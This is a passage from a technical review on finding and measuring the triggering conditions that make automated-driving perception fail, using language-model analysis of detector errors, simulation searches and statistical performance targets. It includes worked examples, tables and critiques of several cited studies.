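*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, uses such models to propose conditions and then tests them against the detector's errors. A language model lists situations in which detection is likely to fail. The method also generates captions for parts of sample images and turns recurring features into further proposals. A vision-language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how well each detected or missed object fits a proposal. The method keeps the proposal if errors become more frequent as the score rises. For example, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected very distant cars because their errors showed no consistent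 trend.

The team needed a set of known weaknesses to measure success. Three researchers studied the errors of several models on about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from a driving dataset, and defined 21 weak slices for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the slices for detection and for a separate segmentation task.

The method produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% were related to one of the experts' slices. Together they covered 90% of those slices. *HiBug2* produced 3,666 combinations of labels, of which 36% were related to an expert slice, and covered 71% of the slices. For the ten images that best fitted each expert slice, the new method was right 73% of the time and *HiBug2* was right 63% of the time.

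A shorter and more accurate list saves engineers a lot of checking, but the 74% probably overstates how often a description would prove right on new recordings. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a language model that had helped to produce the descriptions, also judged whether each one was related to an expert slice. It based this judgement on the meaning of the words, whereas Johnson and colleagues used a stricter test, measuring the network's accuracy on further images.

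The benchmark also cannot show whether the method finds conditions that nobody listed. To get a clean test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' output with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the expert slices, so the only weaknesses left were ones the three researchers had already described.

Another result suggests that much of the success comes from general knowledge. The 73% for the ten best images fell to 62% with only the proposals that the language model made from a description of the task, and to 21% with only those drawn from the images. The proposals made from the task description resemble a checklist that an experienced engineer might write. Those drawn from the images are more likely to include peculiarities of the recordings, and they improved the combined result despite performing poorly alone.

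### Describing the difference between two sets

An engineer could also give a vision-language model one set of images showing pedestrians that a detector missed and another showing pedestrians it detected, and ask how the sets differ. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of comparison, although its sets differ in known features of the objects rather than in whether a detector missed them.

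The method crops each object from its image and shows the model 20 crops from each set. The model proposes ten differences between the sets, and the procedure runs three times with new samples. Another network then ranks the proposals by how well they separate the two full sets.

A language model scored the proposals against the known difference, with half a point for a partial match. The highest-ranked proposal scored 0.73 on average for images from the web, but only 0.56 and 0.64 for two collections of real driving images. When the best of the top five proposals was counted instead, the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.88, so it is better for an engineer to check several proposals than to trust the first. The scores are approximate, because the model's judgments matched a human's on about 80% of the proposals in a separate check.

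These scores are for fairly clean sets, in which most images show the difference. When the researchers mixed in unrelated images, accuracy held steady until about half of each set was unrelated, then dropped rapidly. None of the methods worked reliably when the difference was very rare, which seriously limits their use in safety work. In nuImages, one of the driving datasets, only 42 of 784,444 vehicle annotations are ambulances.

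The sampling explains part of the problem. In the umbrella test, a sample of 20 missed pedestrians would contain about five with umbrellas in rain, and a sample of 20 detected pedestrians about one. A model might well identify this difference. But if a condition appears in only two of the 250 misses, three samples of 20 have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, so most searches would give the model no example of the condition.

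In a trial without a known answer, Truetsch and colleagues compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston. They found support for all eight top proposals in annotations or public statistics, and five of the eight concerned construction work. This result could help a company that plans to extend its ODD from Boston to Singapore, since SMIRK's anomaly check had trouble with a road worker. But it only establishes that Singapore has more construction workers in its traffic, and doesn't show whether a detector misses them.

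### Association and cause

A condition associated with more misses may not be their cause. Adee and colleagues accept that an unrecorded third factor could explain the effect of traffic density. For example, busy highways might carry a higher share of lorries. If the detector misplaces the bounding boxes of long vehicles, some of those vehicles would count as missed, and density would be associated with misses without causing them. The experts had named vehicle dimensions as often as density, but nobody tested their effect.

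Traffic density may be such a third factor for occlusion. Vehicles hide one another more in dense traffic, and the refitted network also links density directly to misses. Some misses that an analyst would attribute to occlusion could instead be due to something else about dense traffic, such as laser pulses reflecting off several vehicles.

Analysts can check for this by comparing similar cases. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, match each object in the smaller of two groups with the most similar object in the other, and discard pairs whose members differ too much. Suppose many of the umbrella images in the invented test were taken at dusk. The analyst pairs each of the 500 umbrella carriers with a pedestrian without an umbrella in similar light and at a similar distance. If the detector misses 2% of these matched pedestrians,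 the umbrella probably explains the 12% miss rate. If it misses 9%, light and distance account for most of the difference, and the umbrella adds only three percentage points.

The three researchers tried this with 24,424 appearances of pedestrians in a driving simulator. A segmentation network, which assigns a class to each pixel, outlined some of the simulator's pedestrian figures less accurately than others. When the researchers matched appearances on features such as distance and visibility, they found that the figure itself caused the lower accuracy in only some of these cases. A team that collected more training images of every poorly outlined figure would have wasted part of its effort.

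Matching works only for features that someone recorded. A simulator can record them all automatically, but data from real drives has few labels. If people with umbrellas often wear dark raincoats and nobody recorded clothing colour, the team will still attribute misses caused by the coats to the umbrellas. They would not expect the system to miss people in dark coats on dry days.

Retraining a detector provides a different kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues retrained one with extra weight on images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Its mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6 out of 100, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. This suggests that the description identified useful training images, but it does not prove that the person in front of the bicycle caused the misses. Extra weight on other difficult bicycle images might have helped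 as much.

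## Testing and searching in simulation

A simulator can produce any number of image pairs that differ in only one detail, such as an umbrella. Such pairs are rare in recordings. Engineers can use a simulator to confirm a suspected triggering condition by running the same scenario with and without the condition. They can also search for unsuspected conditions by having software vary a scenario until the vehicle crashes or nearly does.

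### Raising the strength of a condition

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues build the confirming test into AVL SCENIUS, a commercial tool suite for designing and running test scenarios. It works as follows:

1. Engineers run the function in a nominal scenario, without any suspected condition, and record its safety metrics.
2. They select a potential triggering condition, and the software applies its limits to the scenario. Heavy snow, for example, also reduces road friction to 80% of normal.
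3. The software generates a matrix of test cases within these limits.
4. The engineers compare the metrics with the nominal run. If the condition pushes a metric outside its tolerable range, they no longer call it "potential", and the matrix shows the strength at which the effect begins to matter.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues' braking robot, SPIDER, is a suitable test case. It has a 16-line LiDAR at each corner, and its software merges the sensors' data into a grid of occupied and free cells. At 50 km/h, the robot brakes when an obstacle comes within 40.1 metres. The team proposes time to collision as a metric but reports no measurements.

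Their parameters are enough to calculate what a matrix might look like. The robot takes one second to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road. If its speed stays constant during the response and its braking weakens in proportion to the friction, the results are:

| LiDAR detects the obstacle at | Normal friction | 80% friction | 70% friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Stops 7.0 m short | Stops 2.1 m short | Hits it at 11 km/h |
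| 36 m | Stops 2.8 m short | Hits it at 14 km/h | Hits it at 22 km/h |
| 30 m | Hits it at 20 km/h | Hits it at 29 km/h | Hits it at 32 km/h |

On a dry road, the robot needs to detect the obstacle at least 33.2 metres away. With a detection range of 50 metres, it can tolerate a drop in friction to about 73%. A range of 36 metres and a friction of 80% are each harmless alone but cause a collision together. Snow can reduce both, so a matrix that varies only one of them would miss the collision.

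The robot's developers count a slippery road as a potential triggering condition, although Czarnecki and Kuwajima's model excludes road friction. The numbers in the table are the same whether or not slippery roads are counted.

Time to collision measures only one of the robot's two hazards. The other is braking for an object that doesn't exist, which the team expects in heavy fog if the LiDAR registers the droplets as an obstacle. Testing for this requires an empty road and counting how often the robot brakes unnecessarily.

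The LiDAR's reduced range in snow is also an assumption in the table, though it may be what an engineer most wants to know. A simulator needs the same information, either as a fixed range or as a model of how laser light behaves in snow. If the engineer enters a range of 36 metres, the test shows what the vehicle does with that range, but not that snow reduces the range to 36 metres.

### Degrading real recordings

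Engineers can avoid modelling the whole scene by taking real sensor data and adding a disturbance. Possenti and colleagues have published a toolkit for this with 94 routines, which they demonstrate on Boreas, a dataset of recorded drives:

| Category | Camera | LiDAR | Radar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 15 | 8 | 3 | Cracked lens |
| Environmental | 13 | 10 | 11 | Dirt on the sensor's window |
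| Calibration | 4 | 2 | 3 | LiDAR out of line with the vehicle |
| Software | 6 | 4 | 6 | Lower half of an image missing |
| Synergistic | 3 | 3 | 3 | Cracked lens with condensation |

The 34 environmental routines are the ones that imitate triggering conditions. Most of the others imitate faults.

Routines with a graded effect have four levels, from mild to extreme. An engineer can run a detector on the original images and on each degraded version. Since everything else in the image stays the same, the routine must have caused any additional misses. This isolates the cause better than matching umbrella carriers with similar pedestrians who have no umbrella.

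The toolkit also applies disturbances in bursts of consecutive frames. Dirt keeps the same pattern throughout a burst, while transient disturbances change from frame to frame. Engineers can therefore test for the more dangerous consecutive misses as well as scattered ones. However, the recorded car doesn't react when the software under test commands braking. Hoss and colleagues call this open-loop testing. It can reveal missed objects, but finding out whether the misses lead to a collision requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions change what happens next.

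Possenti's team illustrated the routines on one frame per sensor. For some illustrations, they chose the pattern with the strongest effect out of 100 random ones. They did not run a detector on the results, so the toolkit provides a way to measure how a condition affects detection, but no measurements yet.

Its severity levels are also not calibrated against real sensors. For example, the LiDAR fog routine multiplies the intensity of a return from distance *r* by exp(−2*σr*), where *σ* is 3.912 divided by the visibility in metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, a return from 40 metres away keeps about 4% of its intensity. A real LiDAR might not register such a faint return, but the routine keeps it because it discards only returns from beyond the visibility limit. A detector that uses only point positions could therefore pass the simulated test and fail in real fog.

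The researchers state that the formula only sets the severity levels and does not model the LiDAR's detection range. They advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. If a detector fails in "severe" fog, the team has good reason to test it in real fog but can't translate "severe" into a visibility limit for the ODD.

### Minimising a safety margin

Both methods require someone to name the condition first, whereas a search requires only a list of parameters that may vary. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), distinguishes several levels of detail in a scenario. A functional scenario is described in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in low sun". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as a sun elevation between 0 and 30 degrees. A concrete scenario gives each parameter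 a single value, so that a simulator can run it.

A search looks within a logical scenario for the concrete scenarios with the lowest safety margin. The margin is a number, such as the distance left when the car has stopped, and a negative value means the car violated the limit. An optimiser runs a few scenarios, calculates their margins, tries new values near the worst ones and repeats until it has used its allotted runs. An evolutionary algorithm does this by randomly altering and recombining the worst scenarios. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, over many attempts, to make changes that reduce the margin.

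In an invented example, a car drives at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into the road *d* metres ahead, with the sun *e* degrees above the horizon behind her. With a delay of half a second and braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 19 metres to stop. Glare delays the detection by a time *t*, which is 0.2 seconds for every degree that the sun is below 10 degrees. The margin in metres is then:

*m = d − 19 − 13.9 × t*

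The software doesn't know this formula and sees only the result of each run:

| Run | Sun angle | Pedestrian distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 50 m | 31.0 m |
| 2 | 20° | 35 m | 16.0 m |
| 3 | 12° | 35 m | 16.0 m |
| 4 | 6° | 35 m | 4.9 m |
| 5 | 4° | 35 m | −0.7 m (collision) |
| 6 | 4° | 30 m | −5.7 m (collision) |

Lowering the sun from 20 to 12 degrees changes nothing, so an optimiser that follows only small improvements might miss the sun's effect at other angles. Spreading the initial runs over the whole range of angles makes this less likely.

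If the range of distances includes 10 metres, the search will favour that distance, because the margin is lowest when the pedestrian is closest. But even a perfect detector could not prevent a collision at 10 metres, so the engineers would learn nothing about glare from it. They have to either exclude distances below 19 metres or rerun each scenario with perfect detection for comparison.

For distances between 20 and 60 metres, about 11% of all parameter combinations end in a collision. Random sampling would find a collision about once every nine runs on average, so an optimiser is of little use here. Optimisers become useful when there are many parameters and failures are rare. The number of collisions an optimiser finds is a poor guide to how often the car would crash on the road, because it keeps sampling the same dangerous region. A hundred collisions at slightly different sun angles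 may all come from one triggering condition.

### Layouts written by language models

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models in place of an optimiser. They argue that evolutionary algorithms need extensive configuration and that reinforcement learning needs millions of training runs. Their system under test is a simulated robot in the Unity-3D game engine. It starts in the middle of a circular room and has to visit numbered tiles around the edge in sequence without hitting obstacles. The robot has seven LiDAR beams for sensing, and a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses its movements.

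The search runs in a loop on a single laptop:

1. A language model, Qwen3-Coder, receives descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements. It writes four layouts at a time, each with coordinates and a description in words.
2. Nemotron 3, a different language model, criticises the layouts, and Qwen3-Coder revises them.
3. The simulator runs each layout 50 times, because the robot's network chooses its actions partly at random.
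4. If the robot completes no more than 45 of the 50 runs, collides more than 24 times or visits fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, Qwen3-Coder writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it writes layouts that differ from the recent ones.

The researchers tested 512 of these layouts and 512 from each of two random generators, with 25,600 runs per set. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs with one random generator and 79.6% with the other, which always placed at least five obstacles. It failed the remaining runs, about 4,600 and 5,200 respectively, by running out of time or visiting a wrong tile. It completed fewer runs on the layouts written by the language models than on either random set and collided more often. A collision doesn't end a run, so a completed run may include several.

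The comparison favours the language models because their layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random generators' layouts varied over the whole range. More tiles give the robot more chances to fail, however the obstacles are arranged. A random generator that always placed ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the language models' layouts also had more than ten obstacles, which broke the researchers' own limit.

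The language models also covered the room less evenly and tended to place obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to supplement random generation.

### One failing layout

Under their definition, a layout is a triggering condition if the robot violates a safety limit at any moment while it runs. This definition is too broad. If failures were spread evenly over the random layouts, at a rate of 18%, practically every layout would fail at least once in 50 runs and so count as a triggering condition.

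ISO's definition refers to a condition of a scenario, and a full list of coordinates is the scenario itself. A failing layout is therefore better described as an instance of a triggering condition that an analyst still has to identify. Hodge's team takes a step in this direction by grouping layouts with similar descriptions. The three layouts with the lowest rewards and the one with the highest had these results over 50 runs:

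| Description | Collisions | Timeouts | Wrong tiles | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense cluster near the start, revised | 89 | 15 | 7 | 28 |
| Dense cluster near the start | 144 | 2 | 5 | 43 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | 6 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| Obstacles on the most direct routes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

From the top two rows, the researchers conclude that dense clusters near the start are a triggering condition. This is plausible, but the two layouts are not independent examples because one is a revision of the other, and the robot completed more than half of the runs on both. To confirm the condition, the researchers could use a test matrix, keeping the number of obstacles and tiles constant while moving the cluster away from the start in steps, and see whether the failures decrease.

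The layout descriptions also need checking. According to its description, the revised layout has fewer obstacles near the start, which improves reliability. Collisions fell, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15. An analyst who relied on the description alone would have expected an easier layout.

The team's list of triggering conditions also includes a tile behind a gap narrower than the robot. Whatever navigation software it used, the robot could not reach that tile without moving something. It cannot recognise that its way is blocked, so it either keeps trying until time runs out or pushes an obstacle aside. The layout exposes an insufficiency, but the remedy is to make the robot stop and report the problem rather than to train it to find better routes.

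### Rendered images and real ones

The main objection to simulation is that a detector may fail on rendered images for reasons that don't exist on the road. Simulated skin may look like plastic, or the edges of a coat may be sharper than any real lens would show. The reverse error is more dangerous. If the simulator doesn't reproduce the streaks a worn wiper leaves on the windscreen, the detector may pass every simulated rain test and miss pedestrians in real rain.

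Hoss and colleagues consider real-world tests essential for perception because sensors interact with their surroundings in complex ways that are hard to simulate. They think simulation can greatly reduce the need for real tests of vehicle parts that consist mostly of software. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues name realistic sensor models as the main difficulty of simulation because they are complex to develop and need a lot of computing power.

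The objection is therefore weaker for some failures than for others. A simulator can calculate SPIDER's stopping distance well if it has the right values for speed, delay and friction. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which even a crude simulation uncovered bugs in a robot's navigation, and a robot that gets stuck behind simulated boxes may well get stuck behind real ones. But to test whether a camera network finds a pale coat in glare, the simulator would have to closely imitate lens reflections, exposure control and image processing.

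Failures found by a search may include a higher share of simulator artefacts than failures found by random sampling. An optimiser seeks the lowest margin, whether that margin comes from a weakness in the detector or a flaw in the simulator. If the simulator draws a pedestrian badly at one sun angle, the optimiser will find that angle and keep sampling there.

Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality in both directions. Suppose they recreate 40 simulated failures on a test track, and 26 (65%) occur again. Developers who tried to fix the other 14 would be working on problems that may not exist. Suppose the engineers also rebuild 30 real failures in the simulator, and 12 (40%) occur again. This result is more worrying, because searching in the simulator would not have found the other 18.

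Neither Hodge's team nor Possenti's measured such rates. Hodge's team acknowledges the gap and plans to try its layouts on physical hardware. Possenti's team intends to compare its artificial rain and snow with the real drives in rain and snow in Boreas. This comparison could show whether a detector misses the same kinds of object in both, which matters more than whether the images look alike.

Until someone has made this kind of comparison for a given simulator and sensor, a perception failure in simulation is good evidence of a potential triggering condition, but engineers still need to confirm it with the real sensor, as in the road-sweeper trial with real umbrellas and cartons. They can't recreate every simulated failure, so it is best to start with failures that persist when details that shouldn't matter are changed, such as the pedestrian's 3D model or the texture of the road. A failure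 that disappears with a different road texture may be an artefact of the simulation, or the detector may really be that sensitive to texture, and engineers can only tell which by testing it on real images.

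## Measuring performance under a triggering condition

Tests in simulation or on a track can confirm that low sun makes a detector miss pedestrians. To decide whether the car is still safe enough, engineers also need to know how often the detector errs in low sun and how often the car encounters it. They combine the two rates and compare the result with a performance target, a limit on the detector's error rate derived from the risk accepted for the whole vehicle.

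### From accepted risk to a performance target

An annex to ISO 21448 works backwards from the accepted rate of a harm to the tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* sets out the calculation:

*A = R × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)*

*A* is the accepted rate of the harm, and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour (*HB*). The other factors are the probabilities that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone (*E*), that nobody averts the harm (*C*), and that the harm is as severe as the criterion specifies (*S*).

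In the earlier example of unintended braking, human drivers caused one rear-end collision every 3 million kilometres, and the benchmark treated every needless braking event as a collision. Suppose instead that another vehicle is close behind in 10% of these events and its driver fails to stop in 20% of those cases. Only 2% of needless braking events then end in a collision, so the car may brake needlessly once every 60,000 kilometres. To show with confidence *γ* that the car meets this rate, *R*, the team must drive −ln(1 − *γ*) / *R* kilometres without the car braking needlessly. At 95% confidence, that is about 180,000 kilometres. Demonstrating the accepted collision rate directly would take about 9 million kilometres without a collision.

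In *On Quantification*, Putze and colleagues find three faults in the annex's formula. Each probability should depend on all the earlier steps, not just the previous one. Several hazardous behaviours can lead to the same harm, so the team has to add their contributions. The annex also takes the probabilities from field data as if they were the same for every system. For example, if a car brakes needlessly mainly on busy motorways, someone will be close behind in far more than 10% of those cases.

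One proposed method takes each known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, and multiplies the probability of the triggering condition by the probability of each later step. The sum of these products is an upper limit on the probability of harm, provided that the harm arises only from the listed combinations.

The team still has to get from the vehicle level to the detector level. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW assessed its first level 3 system, ISO 21448 suggests this step but "stays vague" on how to do it. In *The missing link*, Salay and colleagues offer a method for perception that multiplies three probabilities: that the car is in a situation where misses can cause a crash, that the detector then produces a dangerous pattern of misses, and that the pattern ends in a crash. They break the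 second probability down by condition.

### Adding up the conditions

The split uses the law of total probability, the same sum as for the merged checklist entries: the team multiplies each condition's exposure by its conditional error rate and adds the results. In this invented example, an error is an approach in which the detector misses a pedestrian for too long:

| Condition | Exposure | Conditional error rate | Contribution |
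|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 2% | 12% | 0.240% |
| Rain | 10% | 0.4% | 0.040% |
| Everything else | 88% | 0.05% | 0.044% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.324% |

Low sun occurs in 2% of approaches but accounts for 74% of the errors. Halving the error rate in low sun would reduce total errors by 37%, while halving it in all other conditions would reduce them by only 13%.

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every case. If an approach takes place in rain with low sun ahead and the analyst counts it in both rows, the sum is too high, though this errs on the safe side.

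The formula also requires the correct exposure for each condition, which is the share of dangerous situations in which the condition holds. This share can differ from the overall frequencies that Salay and colleagues suggest taking from weather bureaus for rain and from sales statistics for vehicle colours. Rain, for example, is more common than average among approaches on slippery roads. The car's own software can also alter exposures, for instance by avoiding busy roads on which the detector performs poorly.

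### A stopped car in a crowded street

Salay's team tried the method on PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in LiDAR point clouds, using KITTI, a dataset of drives around Karlsruhe in Germany. In their scenario, a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car. The tracker compensates for nine missed frames, but five more without braking can cause a crash if they come at the worst moment. The dangerous pattern is therefore at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

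The researchers expected more misses in crowded scenes, which they defined as having more than ten objects within 40 metres:

| | Crowded scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the dataset | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Frames tested | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate for the car ahead | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Upper limit on that rate, at 99% confidence | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Resulting limit on the dangerous pattern | 0.206% | 0.00115% |
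| Contribution to the total | 0.00886% | 0.00112% |

The total is about 0.01%, or one approach in 10,000. Crowded scenes account for 89% of it, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there, because the sample has only 67 frames. With so few frames, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%, and the chance of 14 misses rises very steeply with that rate. If the measured rates were exactly right, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of the total. The result is a good reason to record more crowded scenes, but it isn't evidence that the detector has trouble with them.

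The calculation also assumes that misses are independent of each other. On that assumption, a detector can miss the car ahead in about 5.4% of frames and still produce the dangerous pattern in only one approach in a million. Salay and colleagues accept that the assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector may miss in every frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 went unrecognised in every frame, the dangerous pattern would occur in at least 0.1% of approaches, ten times their total.

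### What an average conceals

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a camera detector's performance separately for each combination of weather and time of day. They tested a YOLOv12 network on BDD100K, the driving dataset with many night scenes, and counted how many of the annotated people it found:

| Situation | People | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 65% |
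| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% |

The overall detection rate is close to the rate for clear days, so it doesn't show the poor result in fog. The fog rate is uncertain because it comes from only 22 people, who may have appeared in only a few images. The detector found five of them, or 23%, but the method gives 25% because it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group. In the most extreme case, the data contained a single truck in fog at night, which the detector missed. The method estimates a detection rate of 33% rather than zero and marks the estimate as mostly guesswork.

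Herd and colleagues list fog at dawn or dusk among the situations where performance looks adequate but needs more testing. That description is generous for a result of 25%, which already gives developers reason to keep the function off in such fog, although more data would help.

Estimates for small groups are also sensitive to wrong labels. If someone mislabelled 22 people from clear days (0.5% of that group) as being in fog, the estimate for fog would rise from 25% to about 44%.

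### Moving a threshold to another condition

Developers often reduce errors by having software reject uncertain detections. They choose the uncertainty threshold using recorded data, usually from a mixture of conditions or from good weather. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether such a threshold still meets its performance target under a different condition.

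Their detector finds cars in LiDAR data. It combines four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points, and reports a car only if at least three of the four find it. They measure the uncertainty of a detection in two ways. The spatial measure rises as the networks disagree about the position and size of the box, and the existence measure rises as their confidence falls. The software rejects a detection if the chosen measure exceeds the threshold.

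The performance target limits the share of the software's accepted detections that are wrong. Patel and Jung calculate this share for each frame and average it over all frames. A detection is wrong if the car doesn't exist (a false positive) or if the box is too far from the real car. Missed cars do not count against the target.

To choose the threshold, they use a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021). It starts with the strictest candidate and uses the recorded data to test whether the error share is within the limit. It then moves to more lenient candidates and stops at the first one that fails. The last threshold to pass meets the limit with at least 95% probability, but only on data distributed like the selection data. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, methods of this kind control an average over that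 distribution. If nine frames in ten were dry, the average could be within the limit while the error share in the wet frames was far above it.

Patel and Jung therefore take a threshold selected in one condition, apply it unchanged in another and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the error share there. With a limit of 10%, the possible outcomes are:

- **Applicable:** The whole interval is within the limit, for example 4% to 8%. The data show that the detector meets the target in the new condition.
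- **Not applicable:** The whole interval is above the limit, for example 12% to 19%. The data show that it does not.
- **Not determined:** The interval includes values on both sides, for example 7% to 13%. The data do not settle the question.

If even the strictest candidate fails in the original condition, there is no threshold to transfer.

### Results by frame and by recording

The researchers used KITTI and nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes about 20 seconds long. Each dataset had its own trained detector. They moved thresholds between near and far distances in each dataset, between clear weather and rain in nuScenes, and between the two datasets. They set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% before computing any outcome. They also set limits of 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaves, not as performance targets.

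Counting each frame as independent evidence gave a decision, applicable or not applicable, in 168 of 240 cases. The 240 cases include five random divisions of the same recordings, so they are not 240 separate experiments.

At the 1% limit, moving the spatial threshold from nuScenes to KITTI was the only transfer that was inapplicable in all five divisions. Two transfers between distances were inapplicable in some divisions, and no transfer between weather conditions was inapplicable in any. At the exploratory limit of 10%, moving a threshold from near to far or from clear weather to rain was inapplicable in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure. The reverse transfers were always applicable at that limit.

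An "applicable" outcome can have little practical value, because the thresholds that met the 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame in which the software accepts nothing counts as having no errors, so a threshold that accepts detections in only 0.5% of frames meets the limit even if all those detections are wrong. Thresholds used in the same condition they were selected in kept a median of at most 33% of the correct detections, so most of the loss comes from the strict limit rather than the transfer.

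When a correct detection is rejected, the planning software receives no information about that car. Before any rejection, the combined detector found only 40% of the annotated cars in nuScenes, where its networks had completed about half of their normal training. Keeping 29% of those detections would leave about 12% of the annotated cars. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument needs an additional performance target for the share of real cars that reach the planner.

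Counting by frame also overstates the evidence. Annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart, so a scene provides about 40 of them. If the detector mistakes the same roadside container for a car in all 40, the analysis counts one mistake 40 times. Patel and Jung therefore repeated the test with each recorded sequence as a single unit.

This time, only five of the 240 cases led to a decision. All five were from nuScenes and were applicable, but only at the exploratory limit of 10%. The recordings do not show whether a transferred threshold meets the actual target limits.

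The frame results are still useful as a warning. The researchers also tried keeping whole sequences together when splitting the data, while still counting frames. The transfers that had mostly been not applicable remained so in at least four of the five splits. Near-identical frames on both sides of the split therefore do not explain those failures, although the stated error probability still cannot be trusted.

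### More errors with the same separation

Developers commonly judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Patel and Jung compared it with the share of detections that were wrong before any rejection:

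| Transfer | Uncertainty measure | AUROC | Wrong detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

At far distance, the AUROC fell and errors rose. In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the average error share per frame increased from 9% to 17% at the threshold chosen for a 10% limit.

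Rain can increase the share of wrong detections among those the software accepts, even if the uncertainty measure separates correct from wrong detections as well as it does in clear weather. Suppose the threshold accepts half of the correct detections and 14% of the wrong ones in both conditions. Of 1,000 detections in clear weather, 670 are correct and 330 wrong, so the software accepts 335 correct and 46 wrong ones, and 12% of the accepted detections are wrong. In rain, 580 are correct and 420 wrong, so it accepts 290 correct and 59 wrong ones. The share rises to 17% because more of the detections were wrong before the threshold was applied.

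These percentages match the shares Patel and Jung found when they pooled all accepted detections. The average share of wrong detections per frame rose more, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. One wrong detection in a frame with two accepted detections raises that average much more than one in a frame with 20.

The transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. Uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the old threshold was too lenient. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The measure still separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have expected an improvement.

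### How many recordings a claim needs

The smallest amount of data that can show a limit is met follows from a short calculation. Suppose the true error rate is *α*, and each independent unit either contains an error or does not. The probability that *n* units are all free of errors is (1 − *α*)ⁿ. If the team accepts a probability of at most *δ* of being misled by such a lucky sample, it needs (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*. Taking logarithms gives:

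*n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)*

For a limit of 1%, selecting a threshold with *δ* = 0.05 takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 299 units after rounding up. Testing the threshold takes 368 units, because each end of the confidence interval gets half the error probability (*δ* = 0.025). Selection and testing must use different units, so each condition needs 667 in total.

The nuScenes validation data contain 24 daytime rain scenes, which left 9 to 12 each for selection and testing. Even 12 error-free test scenes could show only that the error share is below about 26%. If rain were as common as in these data, a team would have to record more than 4,000 scenes to collect 667 with rain. The team could collect them sooner by driving mainly on wet days, since a test within one condition does not depend on how common that condition is.

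These are minimum figures. If one of the units is entirely wrong, an exact binomial test for selection needs 473 units instead of 299. A stricter limit raises the number roughly in proportion, so a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 units for selection alone. Testing more conditions increases the number of units per test much less. A team that relies on ten outcomes at once should divide *δ* by ten, which raises the units for each test from 368 to 597.

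Showing that a detector fails can take far less data than showing that it works reliably. A few independent scenes full of wrong detections may be enough, so a small rain test is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out.

Redundant sensors can reduce the amount of test data needed. In an example in BMW's framework, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. If their misses are independent, the estimated probability that the car fails to brake is about 0.001%. If testers recorded only whether the car braked, they would need about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

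A condition that affects more than one sensor can remove this benefit, as with the parked lorry that makes both camera and radar miss a pedestrian. If two of the sensors had missed the same pedestrian in heavy spray, the car would have failed to brake once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the estimated rate.

### What "handles rain" would mean

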